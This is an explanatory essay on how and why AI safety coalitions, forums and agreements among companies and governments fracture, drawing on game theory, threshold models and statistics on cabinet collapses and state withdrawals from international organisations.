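# How and why coalitions and forums for AI safety fracture

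## What counts as a fracture, and two explanations of it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Much of this work happens in bodies that bring together parties with different interests, such as AI companies, governments, researchers, trade unions, churches and campaign groups. Some of these bodies are coalitions, in which separate parties act together for a stated aim while each keeps its own interests and leadership. Others are forums, standing bodies or series of meetings where parties negotiate or issue joint statements, with or without binding rules. Many have lost members, split or emptied out since 2016. "Fracture" means any such loss of unity. Its cause is disputed. A member may break away because its settled policy has moved too far from everyone else's, or because of a single quarrel that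 a better-run body would have survived.

There are four broad kinds of AI safety bodies, and members join each for different reasons. One kind is partnerships between companies and civil society groups, which give the companies outside advice and the groups a chance to be heard. The best known is the Partnership on AI, which received its early grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to its *Transparency and Governance*.

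Campaign alliances pool numbers and political reach. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition in September 2026. The coalition says it is needed because no single organisation can change the course of AI development. Its members divide the work into five streams, including policy coordination and developing campaign messages.

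Governments meet at AI summits and in standing networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The members share methods for testing AI systems, but they also pursue their own interests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would keep advocating for American interests in the network.

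Companies also make agreements among themselves. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, share warnings about weaknesses and threats through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members signed an agreement to do so in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*.

### Five forms of fracture

A hypothetical forum has ten members: four companies, three governments and three campaign groups. They meet twice a year and employ a small secretariat. They are considering a draft rule that no company will release a new model until an outside laboratory has tested it, and one of the companies, Company A, dislikes the rule. The forum could fracture in five ways.

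- Exit: a member formally leaves. Company A resigns by letter, and nine members carry on.
- Abstention: a participant stays in the forum but refuses to sign or apply a joint text. Company A keeps its seat, attends the meetings and does not sign the testing rule.
- Split: a group of members walks out together, or the others expel it, and the group usually founds a rival body. All four companies leave and set up an industry forum with a milder rule.
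- Dissolution: the body itself ceases to operate. The ten members close the secretariat and hold no more meetings.
- Hollowing out: the body survives in form while its aim, powers or active membership shrink. All ten names stay on the website, but the testing rule has become a promise to exchange views about testing, and only five members still send anybody.

Political scientists define some of these terms more strictly for organisations of states. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* reserves "exit" for departures from bodies with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. It separates withdrawal, which a state chooses, from suspension, which the other members impose. It also excludes informal gatherings such as the G7, whose participants can change between summits. The AI summits are similarly informal, so a government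 that objects to what happens there has no membership to resign and will usually express its objection by abstaining.

The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, use a standard test for dissolution. An organisation has died if it has fewer than three member states, has held no full meeting for ten consecutive years, or has dissolved its secretariat. A body that merges into another or has a direct successor does not count as dead. The ten-year criterion is of little use for AI bodies, most of which are less than ten years old.

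Hollowing out is harder to see than dissolution and probably more common. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organisations since 1950 by how active they were. She found that about 52 percent were functioning, about 10 percent were essentially dead and nearly 38 percent were "zombies", which keep operating without progress towards their mandates. If AI bodies behave at all similarly, counting only dissolutions would miss most failures. In a later policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past level, which helps to tell a quiet spell from a lasting decline.

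Activity is not enough to judge a coalition by, because its aim can change while its members keep meeting. The government testing network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members dropped "safety" from the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, so the network looks alive by Gray's measure. The new name doesn't show whether the network's aim shrank, which depends on whether its members ever meant to do more than improve the science of testing.

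### How decision rules shape the break

The same disagreement produces different fractures under different decision rules. Suppose nine members of the invented forum want the testing rule and Company A does not.

Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if nobody objects. Company A can block the rule from inside, so it has little reason to leave. The other nine are left frustrated. They can weaken the text until Company A accepts it, and if they do this often enough they hollow out the forum. They can also leave together and found a body without Company A, which is a split. Requiring consensus may do little harm in a technical network, since members can publish what they agree on and list the rest as open questions. The testing network's members did roughly this in San Diego, where they reached what NIST describes as a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations. A forum whose whole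 purpose is one contested rule can do this less easily.

Under majority voting, the nine win and the rule binds Company A, which must then comply, defy the rule or leave. Majority voting therefore makes members more likely to leave, and makes a split more likely when the losing side is large. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission, which decides by vote, is an example. Japan lobbied for years to lift the commission's 1986 moratorium on commercial whaling and failed. It left in 2019, and as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out, the moratorium then no longer bound it.

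Under voluntary signature, a text applies only to those who sign it. If nine members sign and Company A abstains, all ten keep their seats. This is the gentlest of the three rules and the easiest to evade, because the party whose conduct matters most may not sign.

It does allow very different groups to appear on one list. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced a statement of AI principles from conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an American trade union body. Supporters of controls on AI who want different things can sign different texts, which makes their differences visible without anyone having to leave a group. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites*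 (2026) contrasts two such texts. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a ban on AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Pacing the Frontier, which 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed by 6 October 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI down.

The number of members who leave is therefore a poor measure of discontent. A forum that runs on voluntary signatures can go for years without a resignation even though its members agree on very little.

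### Divergence or dispute

The divergence explanation attributes a break to the distance that already existed between one member's preferred policy and that of the others. As the distance grows, the member gets less of what it wants from joint decisions and has less chance of changing them. Eventually almost any disagreement is enough to cause a break, and people blame whichever one happens to come up. The distance can grow because the member changed its policy, because the others changed theirs, or because the body took on new tasks. There is statistical support for this explanation among states. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that countries that leave have often become outliers in their policy preferences, though this is much less useful for predicting when a country will leave than which countries are likely to.

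The dispute explanation starts from the trigger, the event or decision that immediately precedes a break, such as a vote, a contract, an expulsion or a public insult. On this account, the members had ordinary disagreements that the group could have survived, until one decision forced a choice and the group split over it. It would have stayed together with a different chairman, a later vote or a draft without one clumsy sentence.

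If divergence causes the fracture, signs of it should appear well before the break, such as dissenting votes, reservations or threats to leave, and the trigger may be minor. If a dispute causes it, the member should look like an ordinary participant until a particular decision, then break away soon after.

The reasons members give should differ too. A member that has drifted away will tend to complain about the body's general direction, or list grievances that change from year to year. A member in a specific dispute can name the decision it objects to, and usually a remedy. In 2018 Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recount that he negotiated lower costs for the country and withdrew the threat before the notice period ran out. Such a small concession would probably not have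 kept a member whose whole policy had drifted away.

The predictions about who follows the first member out are less definite. An outlier should leave alone, or with the few members whose positions were already close to its own. The rest then agree with one another more than before and, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue in their 2024 article, may band together. A dispute can split a body down the middle, even between members that agreed on nearly everything, so that a whole group leaves at once. It may also start an exit cascade, in which each departure makes the next more likely. But an outlier can also start a cascade if the others depended on its money or were holding back only because it was.

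A member's return is weak evidence for either explanation, since both allow for it and about half of the states that withdraw from an international organisation later rejoin. What changed before the return is more informative. After a divergence, either the member's policy or the body's has to change, often under new leaders, whereas after a dispute, reversing the decision may be enough.

Both explanations can be true of the same break, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose membership is worth 10 points to each company, but distance from the common policy subtracts 8 points for Company A and 3 for Company B. A dispute that subtracts another 4 points from each drives out Company A, whose losses now total 12, but not Company B, whose losses total 7. A dispute that subtracts 8 drives out both. Nearly any dispute would have made Company A leave, so divergence explains why it left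 and the dispute explains only when. Company B would have stayed through any ordinary dispute and left only because this one was large.

We can't observe what would have happened without a dispute, but a member's response to earlier disputes is a fair substitute. Divergence is the better explanation if the member stayed through several disputes of similar size, then left over the next one after its policy had changed. The dispute itself is the better explanation if the member's policy had not changed and the last dispute was clearly bigger than the earlier ones. This method works badly for bodies built around a single rule. Japan's disagreement with the whaling commission, for example, was both a long divergence and a specific dispute.

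The right response depends on whether organisers face a divergence or a dispute. Careful drafting and mediation may save a coalition or forum from a dispute, but they only postpone the losses that a divergence causes. Organisers who face a divergence can admit members that are more alike, give outliers some flexibility or accept that they will lose a few members.

### Six questions, and two ways to get them wrong

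Six questions bring very different breaks into a form that allows comparison:

1. Who left or refused?
2. How far had it already diverged from the others?
3. What was the trigger?
4. What reason did it give?
5. Who followed?
6. What became of the body?

The answer to question 2 has to come from evidence from before the trigger. People who have just quarrelled tend to conclude that they never agreed, and a history written after the break will make almost any member look like a long-standing outlier.

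Answers to question 4 can mislead, because the stated reason may be a pretext. African regional organisations suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after coups there. The three states then left the Economic Community of West African States and formed the Alliance of Sahel States, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe as an effort to save face. A stated reason can also be an initial bargaining position. According to Good Authority, two-thirds of withdrawals aim to negotiate a change.

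People also question the motives of those who join. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who likened the current calls for AI regulation to AT&T's in 1913, which he said served to eliminate competitors. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University thought the comparison not quite accurate. A member's conduct is a better test of its motives than either man's reading of them. A grievance is more credible if the member raised it before the break, asked for something specific and would have stayed if it had received it. If others with the same grievance stayed, something else probably influenced the one that left.

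The other trap is selection, because broken coalitions attract more study than surviving ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 forums broke up, all after a public quarrel, and that 60 of the 80 survivors had quarrels just as bad. Only a quarter of the forums that quarrelled broke up, but a researcher who studied only the broken ones could conclude that quarrels usually end forums. News coverage makes this worse because it reports threats to leave, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that states do not carry out about 90 percent of them. New members also attract less notice than departures. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* counts 13 new partners, which a list of departures would omit.

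Divergence needs the same check against alliances that have not broken. The National reported that at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar called for a ban on AI systems too powerful for humans to control, while the Republican Chip Roy spoke of unemployment and of the dominion that God gave to mankind. They shared a platform despite these differences. Their alliance is too new to show that it will last, but a study of only broken alliances would miss how much disagreement the others contain. This bias affects hollowing out most, because nobody resigns and there is no particular date on which a reporter could notice it.

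## Theory of why members leave and when others follow

A member that dislikes where a coalition is heading can leave, stay and argue, or put up with it. The usual terms for the first two choices, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Dissatisfied customers mostly exit by buying elsewhere. Citizens and party members more often use voice, which covers complaints, votes, proposals and protest.

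Whether voice is worth trying depends on what the member loses by trying it, its chance of success and what the member could get elsewhere. Suppose staying in a forum is worth 2 points to a company, leaving is worth 3, and staying would be worth 6 if the forum changed its policy. Arguing loses the company half a point, and it can still leave if the argument fails. Success would bring 3 points more than leaving, so arguing is the better choice if its chance of success is above one in six. A member whose policy is close to the others' may well have that chance, but may lose it if its policy drifts away from theirs.

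Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes leaving painful. It keeps members inside long enough for voice to work. But voice works partly because members might leave, since the others can safely ignore a member that never will. Governments use this leverage when they bargain with an organisation by threatening to leave it.

Easy exit can also damage an organization. Hirschman had seen the Nigerian state railway stay inefficient even though lorries competed with it. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the railway could survive without their money. If the most demanding members of a safety coalition leave first, fewer people remain to object when its aims shrink, so their exit can hollow it out.

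Hirschman noticed that people can sometimes leave an organization and still be affected by what it does. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools. Similarly, a company that leaves an AI safety forum is still exposed to an AI disaster. Hirschman saw this as a reason to stay and argue. Economists who study cartels and treaties instead stress that those who leave also keep benefiting from any good the remaining members do.

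### Free riding and the stability test

Free riding means enjoying a benefit without helping to provide it. It is a serious problem for cartels. Members agree to sell less so that the price rises, but firms outside the cartel get the same high price without cutting their own sales, so they earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1950 that a merger's promoter can expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

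d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, quote this remark but show that some cartels hold together anyway. A firm that leaves starts to sell more, which lowers the price, and in a small industry the lower price can cost it more than the extra sales bring in. Write M(k) for what each member earns when the cartel has k members, and O(k) for what each outsider earns. The cartel is stable if it passes two tests:

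- No member gains by leaving: M(k) is at least as large as O(k − 1).
- No outsider gains by joining: O(k) is at least as large as M(k + 1).

With a finite number of identical firms, at least one size of cartel always passes both tests. The proof adds firms to the cartel one at a time until the next one would not gain by joining. The resulting cartel can be very small. In the worked example, it has three members however large the industry grows. With the example's demand and cost functions, in an industry of ten firms, the three members earn about 2 percent more than under open competition and the seven outsiders earn nearly 5 percent more.

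In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied the same problem in environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce. He found that when many countries share the resource, these treaties achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), the early models typically predict that only two or three countries will join unless they have an additional incentive.

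In a simple example, ten AI companies can each hold back risky models. Each company that does so adds 1 to every company's payoff, including its own, but also subtracts 3.5 from its own. A company that acts alone loses 2.5, so none does. In a coalition of k members that all hold back, each member gets k − 3.5. This is positive only if the coalition has at least four members, so members of a smaller one stop holding back.

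| Coalition size | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders | 9 |

A coalition of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves, and the leaver gets 0 points instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 4, so nobody joins. A coalition of five is unstable because the other four would continue if one member left, and the leaver would get 4 instead of 1.5. A coalition of ten would be best for everyone, with a total gain of 65 points against 26 for the coalition of four, but any one member would do better still by leaving.

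The five members in the example are identical, so nothing determines which one leaves. They want the same things and have not quarrelled, but one leaves because it is better off outside while the other four carry on. A coalition can therefore lose a member without any divergence or dispute, and anyone who looks only for those two causes will misread the departure.

### Why a small event can be decisive

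The coalition of four holds because it needs every member, but this also makes it fragile. Suppose a rival outside the coalition makes an advance, so that holding back loses more customers and the cost rises from 3.5 to 4.2. Each member would now get −0.2, so all four stop at once. If the cost had started at 3.1, the same rise of 0.7 would have left each member with a gain of 0.2, and the coalition would have survived. The rival's advance therefore breaks the coalition only if each member's gain was already small.

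In this model, the members of a stable coalition always gain little from it. If they gained more, the coalition could survive without one of them, and one would leave. Members keep leaving until the coalition can't survive another departure. Each remaining member's gain is then less than 1, the benefit from one company's restraint. Similarly, in the cartel example with ten firms, a member that left the cartel of three would lose only about 0.3 percent of its profit.

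Margins also move without any particular event. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) recalculates which climate coalitions are stable at each level of temperature, because warming changes what members and outsiders stand to gain. As costs rise, a coalition may need more members to be stable. At a cost of 4.2, a coalition of five would be stable and each member would gain 0.8, so an outsider could keep the existing coalition of four from collapsing by joining it. This calculation doesn't include the time and trust needed to add a member.

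### How one exit leads to others

All four members in the example stop together, but real members often leave one after another, each watching what the others do. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains such sequences with thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does, and it marks the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The paper's main illustration is a riot, in which each additional rioter makes arrest less likely for the rest. It also mentions strikes, migration and people who leave a boring lecture once enough others have walked out.

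Suppose a forum has ten members, one at each threshold from 0 to 9. The member with threshold 0 leaves regardless of what the others do. Its exit is enough for the member with threshold 1 to leave, their two exits are enough for the member with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have gone. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first member would still leave, but nobody would follow, because each of the other nine would be waiting for at least two departures. This change would raise the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6.

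The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of members that have left by round t and F[r(t)] is the share whose thresholds are at or below r(t). The cascade stops when these two shares are equal.

Granovetter warned that in his own version, which had 100 people, a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. Similarly, the number of members who leave a coalition, whether one or many, is poor evidence of how many were unhappy with it.

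The spread of thresholds can matter more than their average. In Granovetter's model of a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, no more than about six people riot if most thresholds are close to the average. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. A coalition could therefore unravel more easily as its members' attachment to it becomes more varied, even if the average stays the same.

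People also give more weight to what their friends do than to what strangers do. In one of Granovetter's examples, 48 of 100 people have joined in, and a man with a threshold of 50 percent would hold back if he weighted everyone equally. But 20 of the 100 are his friends, and 15 of those have joined. He counts each friend twice, so it seems to him that 52.5 percent have joined, and he joins too. Likewise, a coalition member may follow a few close allies out even when the total number of departures is still below that member's threshold.

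A coalition that passes the stability test can still collapse under the threshold model. In the stable coalition of four, every member has a threshold of 1, which means that no member wants to leave first, but one accidental departure would make the other three give up.

Trivial differences between members don't always decide whether a cascade happens. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, note that Granovetter's original article contained no empirical test and that the people in his model follow their thresholds exactly. They ran simulations in which people sometimes act too early or too late. In the less noisy of their two main settings, a member waiting for 20 percent of the group to leave has about a 12 percent chance of leaving in any round when only 10 percent have left. One missing threshold is then less likely to stop a cascade, and the outcome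 becomes more predictable from the composition of the group. If real members are this erratic, the general level of discontent deserves more weight than the exact order of events. The simulations don't show how erratic governments or companies are.

### When the assumptions fail

The worked example assumes identical members. If one of the four, Company A, instead has a cost of 4.2 while the other three stay at 3.5, Company A loses 0.2 by taking part. It leaves, and the remaining three then give up. This looks much more like the divergence explanation, with one outlier whose exit ends the coalition.

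Side payments could prevent it. The four companies together still gain 1.3 points from restraint, and if the other three each give Company A 0.1 points, all four come out ahead. d'Aspremont and colleagues assumed that no such transfers took place. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects several proposals for AI that would work similarly, including a joint research laboratory, a share in the benefits of AI, and access to markets that exclude systems which break the rules. Such inducements would probably work better on a member that finds a rule expensive than on one that objects to it on principle.

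The example also assumes that everyone knows what the others will do. If each of the other three members keeps its word with probability p, restraint is worth 1 + 3p − 3.5 on average, which is positive only if p is above about 83 percent. A rumour that lowered confidence in each partner from 90 to 80 percent would make the agreement worse than having none, even if nobody's costs or aims had changed. Aims can change quickly too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of President Trump rescinding a 2023 executive order that had required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government.

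Secret cheating is a separate problem from leaving, because a coalition can keep all its members while several of them ignore its rules. If one member of the coalition of four secretly stopped restraining itself, it would get 3 instead of 0.5 until the others noticed. Economists often call stable treaties "self-enforcing", but McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the term refers to the agreement's stability, not its enforcement.

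Reputation and repeated dealings might support a much larger coalition. Suppose all ten companies restrain themselves and threaten to stop forever if anyone leaves. A leaver gets 9 once and nothing afterwards, while a member that stays gets 6.5 in every period. Staying is better for any company that values the next period at more than about 28 percent of the present one. But companies may doubt the threat, because after one exit the other nine would still get 5.5 each by continuing to restrain themselves, which gives them a strong reason not to carry it out.

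Much of the disagreement among theorists is about what the remaining members do after one leaves. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) discusses two competing concepts of stability. One is the test above, in which the remaining members do whatever then suits them best. The other comes from cooperative game theory, and a common version assumes that the agreement collapses as soon as anyone leaves, so even a coalition of all ten holds. Barrett's article included a model with endless repetition, but it allowed only punishments that the parties would not later agree to drop, and his pessimistic result still held. Barrett's assumption seems the more realistic one for most AI bodies, since the remaining members usually have work they want to continue.

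The stability test also covers only one departure at a time. d'Aspremont and colleagues acknowledge that exits by large blocs would need a different analysis. A coalition that passes the test may therefore still split if several members can leave together and found a rival body.

### Models of AI developers

Recent work applies these ideas to companies and countries developing advanced AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, is the most pessimistic. Dasdan describes AI development as a dilemma with many players, in which each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if all held back. Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation only if the players are patient, can see one another's actions and expect to keep meeting indefinitely, and he argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. His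 main empirical evidence is the rapid growth of drone use by both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which is a poor guide to how companies or governments behave while they are still negotiating.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dispute the claim that racing always pays. In their model two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed, slower speed, g. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Let α measure how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on how large the disaster risk is:

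- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing can last.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, both racing and mutual restraint can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, mutual restraint can last, and a race in which both firms always go at full speed cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a risk of 0.9, which falls between them. Both firms would prefer mutual restraint, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced. Each firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. They can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever after any breach, if neither can hide its progress for too long. Above the upper boundary, restraint can last no matter how long a new model takes to become visible.

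In the middle range, a single event that destroys trust could turn restraint into a race, as the dispute explanation predicts. Below the lower boundary, restraint would fail even without a dispute. But nobody knows the true risk, and firms disagree about it. A firm that thinks disaster is unlikely will want to race even if it accepts the rest of the model, so different beliefs can divide a coalition whose members have identical interests.

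*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to states and calculates how harmful uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) responds to the objection that any such agreement would be unstable. Stability depends on how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race, and that gain is smaller under some kinds of agreement than others.

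An agreement may also end without a breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that pay to monitor each other. Their stock of computer chips keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumed development, the faster it would reach the frontier. In the paper's example, the time available to respond falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. Once it drops below 6.89 months, at month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

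Gan's dates rest on assumed payoffs and on a scenario in which the follower begins six months behind, so they are not forecasts. But in his model, an agreement can fracture even if neither country changes its policy or starts a dispute, because the margin shrinks until the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

Gan also finds that a pause is harder to sustain between countries with similar capabilities. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So members with similar power may be harder to keep together, even though similar policies should help.

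*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that violations are easier to see in a race with few laboratories, but that each deal still takes money and effort to arrange and verify. Companies have made safety pledges to governments and to one another, but pledges that nobody checks lack the monitoring that most of these models depend on.

Some critics suspect that slowing AI would mainly protect established firms. The stability test can't show whether they are right, because the arithmetic is the same for companies that hold back dangerous products and companies that hold back output to raise prices. If the critics are right about a particular agreement, the public would gain from its collapse.

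## Statistics on falling governments and on states leaving international organisations

In the models above, a coalition can break over a slow divergence, one event or neither. To learn which happens in practice, we need records of many coalitions, including those that held. Political scientists have built such records for coalition governments, in which several parties share a cabinet, and for international organisations. The research on governments is older, and for years researchers disagreed over two explanations that closely resemble divergence and dispute.

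### Attributes and events in coalition governments

King, Alt and colleagues (1990) note in *A Unified Model of Cabinet Dissolution in Parliamentary Democracies* that some Western European cabinets have lasted nearly 20 years while others collapsed after a few days. The first studies explained these differences by attributes a government has from its first day, such as whether its parties hold a majority in parliament.

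In 1984 Eric Browne, John Frendreis and Dennis Gleiber proposed that critical events bring governments down. *The Impact of Cabinet Reshuffles* (Giannetti, 2023) lists deaths of legislators, scandals, economic downturns and sudden shifts in public opinion as examples. These events occur at random and each has some probability of ending a government, so a government that falls early may just have been unlucky.

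This argument is easier to test with a hazard rate, which measures the risk that something ends in the next short period, given that it has lasted until now. If the hazard rate is constant at h per month, the share of governments still in office after t months is e^(−ht). After 24 months, 38 percent of governments are still in office if the rate is 4 percent a month, and 15 percent if it is 8 percent.

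Shocks that arrive at the same average rate throughout a government's life produce a constant hazard, or risk of falling, so a government in its twentieth month is no more likely to fall in the next month than one formed last week. Browne, Frendreis and Gleiber modelled the lifetimes of Western cabinets this way, and Giannetti credits them with showing that random shocks carry a certain probability of ending a government. But a good fit between the model and the data is only indirect evidence about events, because it doesn't show how many scandals and downturns governments survived.

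Differences between governments can also distort the curve. Suppose half of all governments face a constant 8 percent risk of falling each month and the other half face 2 percent, for an average of 5 percent. The weaker governments tend to fall first, so after 24 months the average among the survivors is only about 3.1 percent, even though no government has become safer. Researchers have to measure these differences before interpreting how the risk changes with age.

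King and colleagues did this by combining the two approaches, using the political scientist Kaare Strøm's data. In their model, seven features of a cabinet and of the bargaining that produced it set the hazard, and chance determines when the government falls. They also allowed for governments that ended only because an election was due, which would otherwise look like collapses. Once the model included the seven features, adding a separate indicator for each country would not have improved its explanatory power.

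The combined model shows why single cases are weak evidence about what makes governments fall. If one government has a hazard of 4 percent a month and another has 8 percent, the second is twice as likely to fall in any given month, but the first will still fall before it about one time in three. Someone who studied only a pair in which the first fell sooner could conclude that structure has no effect on how long governments last.

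Paul Warwick and Stephen Easton repeated the analysis in 1992 and agreed about the features, but argued that the risk of falling rises as a government ages. Alt and King responded in *Transfers of Governmental Power* (1994) with an analysis suggesting that the risk is constant. Warwick's work in this period also found that governments whose parties are far apart ideologically tend to fall sooner, which is the closest this research comes to a direct test of divergence.

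A rising risk would mean that something builds up over time, such as grievances or the temptation of an election. The total number of governments that fell isn't enough to show whether the risk rose. A hazard of 2 percent a month in the first year and 6 percent in the second leaves 38 percent of governments in office after 24 months, the same share as a constant hazard of 4 percent. At 12 months, however, 79 percent survive in the first case and 62 percent in the second. Testing whether tension accumulates in a coalition therefore requires the dates of departures as well as their number.

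### Why the same shock ends one government and spares another

In a 1995 paper, Arthur Lupia and Kaare Strøm offered a reason for the risk to rise. In their account, a shock starts a negotiation by changing what each party could get outside the coalition. Party leaders then decide whether to keep the current government, form a different one without an election, or call an early election.

For example, a small governing party might gain 1 point from each three-month period in office. After a favourable opinion poll, it expects an immediate election to be worth 3 points after campaign costs. If the parliament has eight periods left, staying is worth 8 points, so the party stays in government. With the same poll and the same policies but only two periods left, staying is worth 2 points, so the party wants an election unless its partners offer a concession worth more than 1 point.

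In *Cabinet Terminations and Critical Events*, Diermeier and Stevenson (2000) derived predictions from a version of this model in which shocks arrive at random. As the deadline for the next election approaches, early elections should become more likely, the risk of replacement without an election may stay flat or fall, and the total risk of a government ending should rise. They tested these predictions on 15 countries, using a method that does not assume how risk changes with time, and found qualified support. They considered the strategic approach more promising than a non-strategic one, but thought a satisfactory account would need a more fully dynamic model.

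Diermeier and Stevenson's earlier article, *Cabinet survival and competing risks* (1999), had already partly resolved the disagreement over whether the risk of a government falling rises over time or stays constant. It separated governments that were replaced without an election from those that ended in an election. Over a government's life, the risk of replacement stayed constant, while the risk of an early election rose. The features that predicted replacement did not explain early elections. According to Diermeier and Stevenson, previous studies had in effect analysed only replacements.

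Different kinds of ending can therefore have different causes, even in the same set of coalitions. If a study of AI bodies combines exits, splits and dissolutions, its average might not describe any of them.

*Constitutional power and competing risks* uses data from Eastern and Western Europe and finds that constitutional rules strongly affect both how long governments last and how they end. Some constitutions leave cabinets largely free to choose how they end, while others restrict them and give the head of state a part in the decision. A dispute that leads to an election in one country may lead to a new cabinet in another. Similarly, the same disagreement in a forum can lead to an exit or an abstention, depending on how the forum makes decisions.

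### How often states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 488 exits from international organisations since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. Of these, 387 were withdrawals up to 2022, or between three and four a year, and the rest were suspensions. Withdrawals have not become more common in recent years, despite the attention given to Brexit and US departures.

The two researchers' publications contain several other totals, which look contradictory but mostly count different things.

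| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 488 | Withdrawals and suspensions since 1914 |
| More than 400 | Announcements of withdrawal, 1913–2022 |
| 387 | Withdrawals, 1914–2022 |
| 334 | Announcements of withdrawal, 1913–2014 |
| 252 | Years in which a particular organisation had at least one announcement, up to 2014 |

The lowest figure is much smaller than the one above it because several members sometimes announce in the same year that they are leaving the same organisation. A government can also withdraw an announcement before it takes effect, which probably explains much of the gap between 387 and the total of more than 400.

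Estimates of the share of leaving states that later return vary too. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put it at 40 percent in their 2024 article and at about half in their 2026 brief. A longer record gives states more time to return, which may account for some of the difference.

Most of the recorded withdrawals come from searches of news reports, since organisations do not report membership changes to any common register. This method works well for Brexit but is more likely to miss a small state that quietly left a minor technical body in the 1930s. The early totals may therefore be too low, and a rate that appears steady over the century could hide some decline.

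### Leaving as a way to bargain

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue in *Exit from International Organizations* that most of these exits are attempts to change an organisation. They build on Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. States begin with voice, by debating, voting and making private deals. If that fails, a state can threaten to leave, then announce its departure, then go. At each step, the other members must consider whether losing the state would be worse for them than giving way.

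A threat to leave an international organisation is credible partly because leaving damages a country's standing, and a government that was only mildly annoyed would have little reason to accept that damage. After an exit, firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade the country, other governments are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it has less chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

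Like the divergence explanation, this theory predicts that outliers will leave. It adds that a state's changing power helps to explain when it acts on the dissatisfaction that divergence causes. A declining state has a reason to act early because it expects to have even less influence later, whereas a rising state can wait. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find both patterns in their data.

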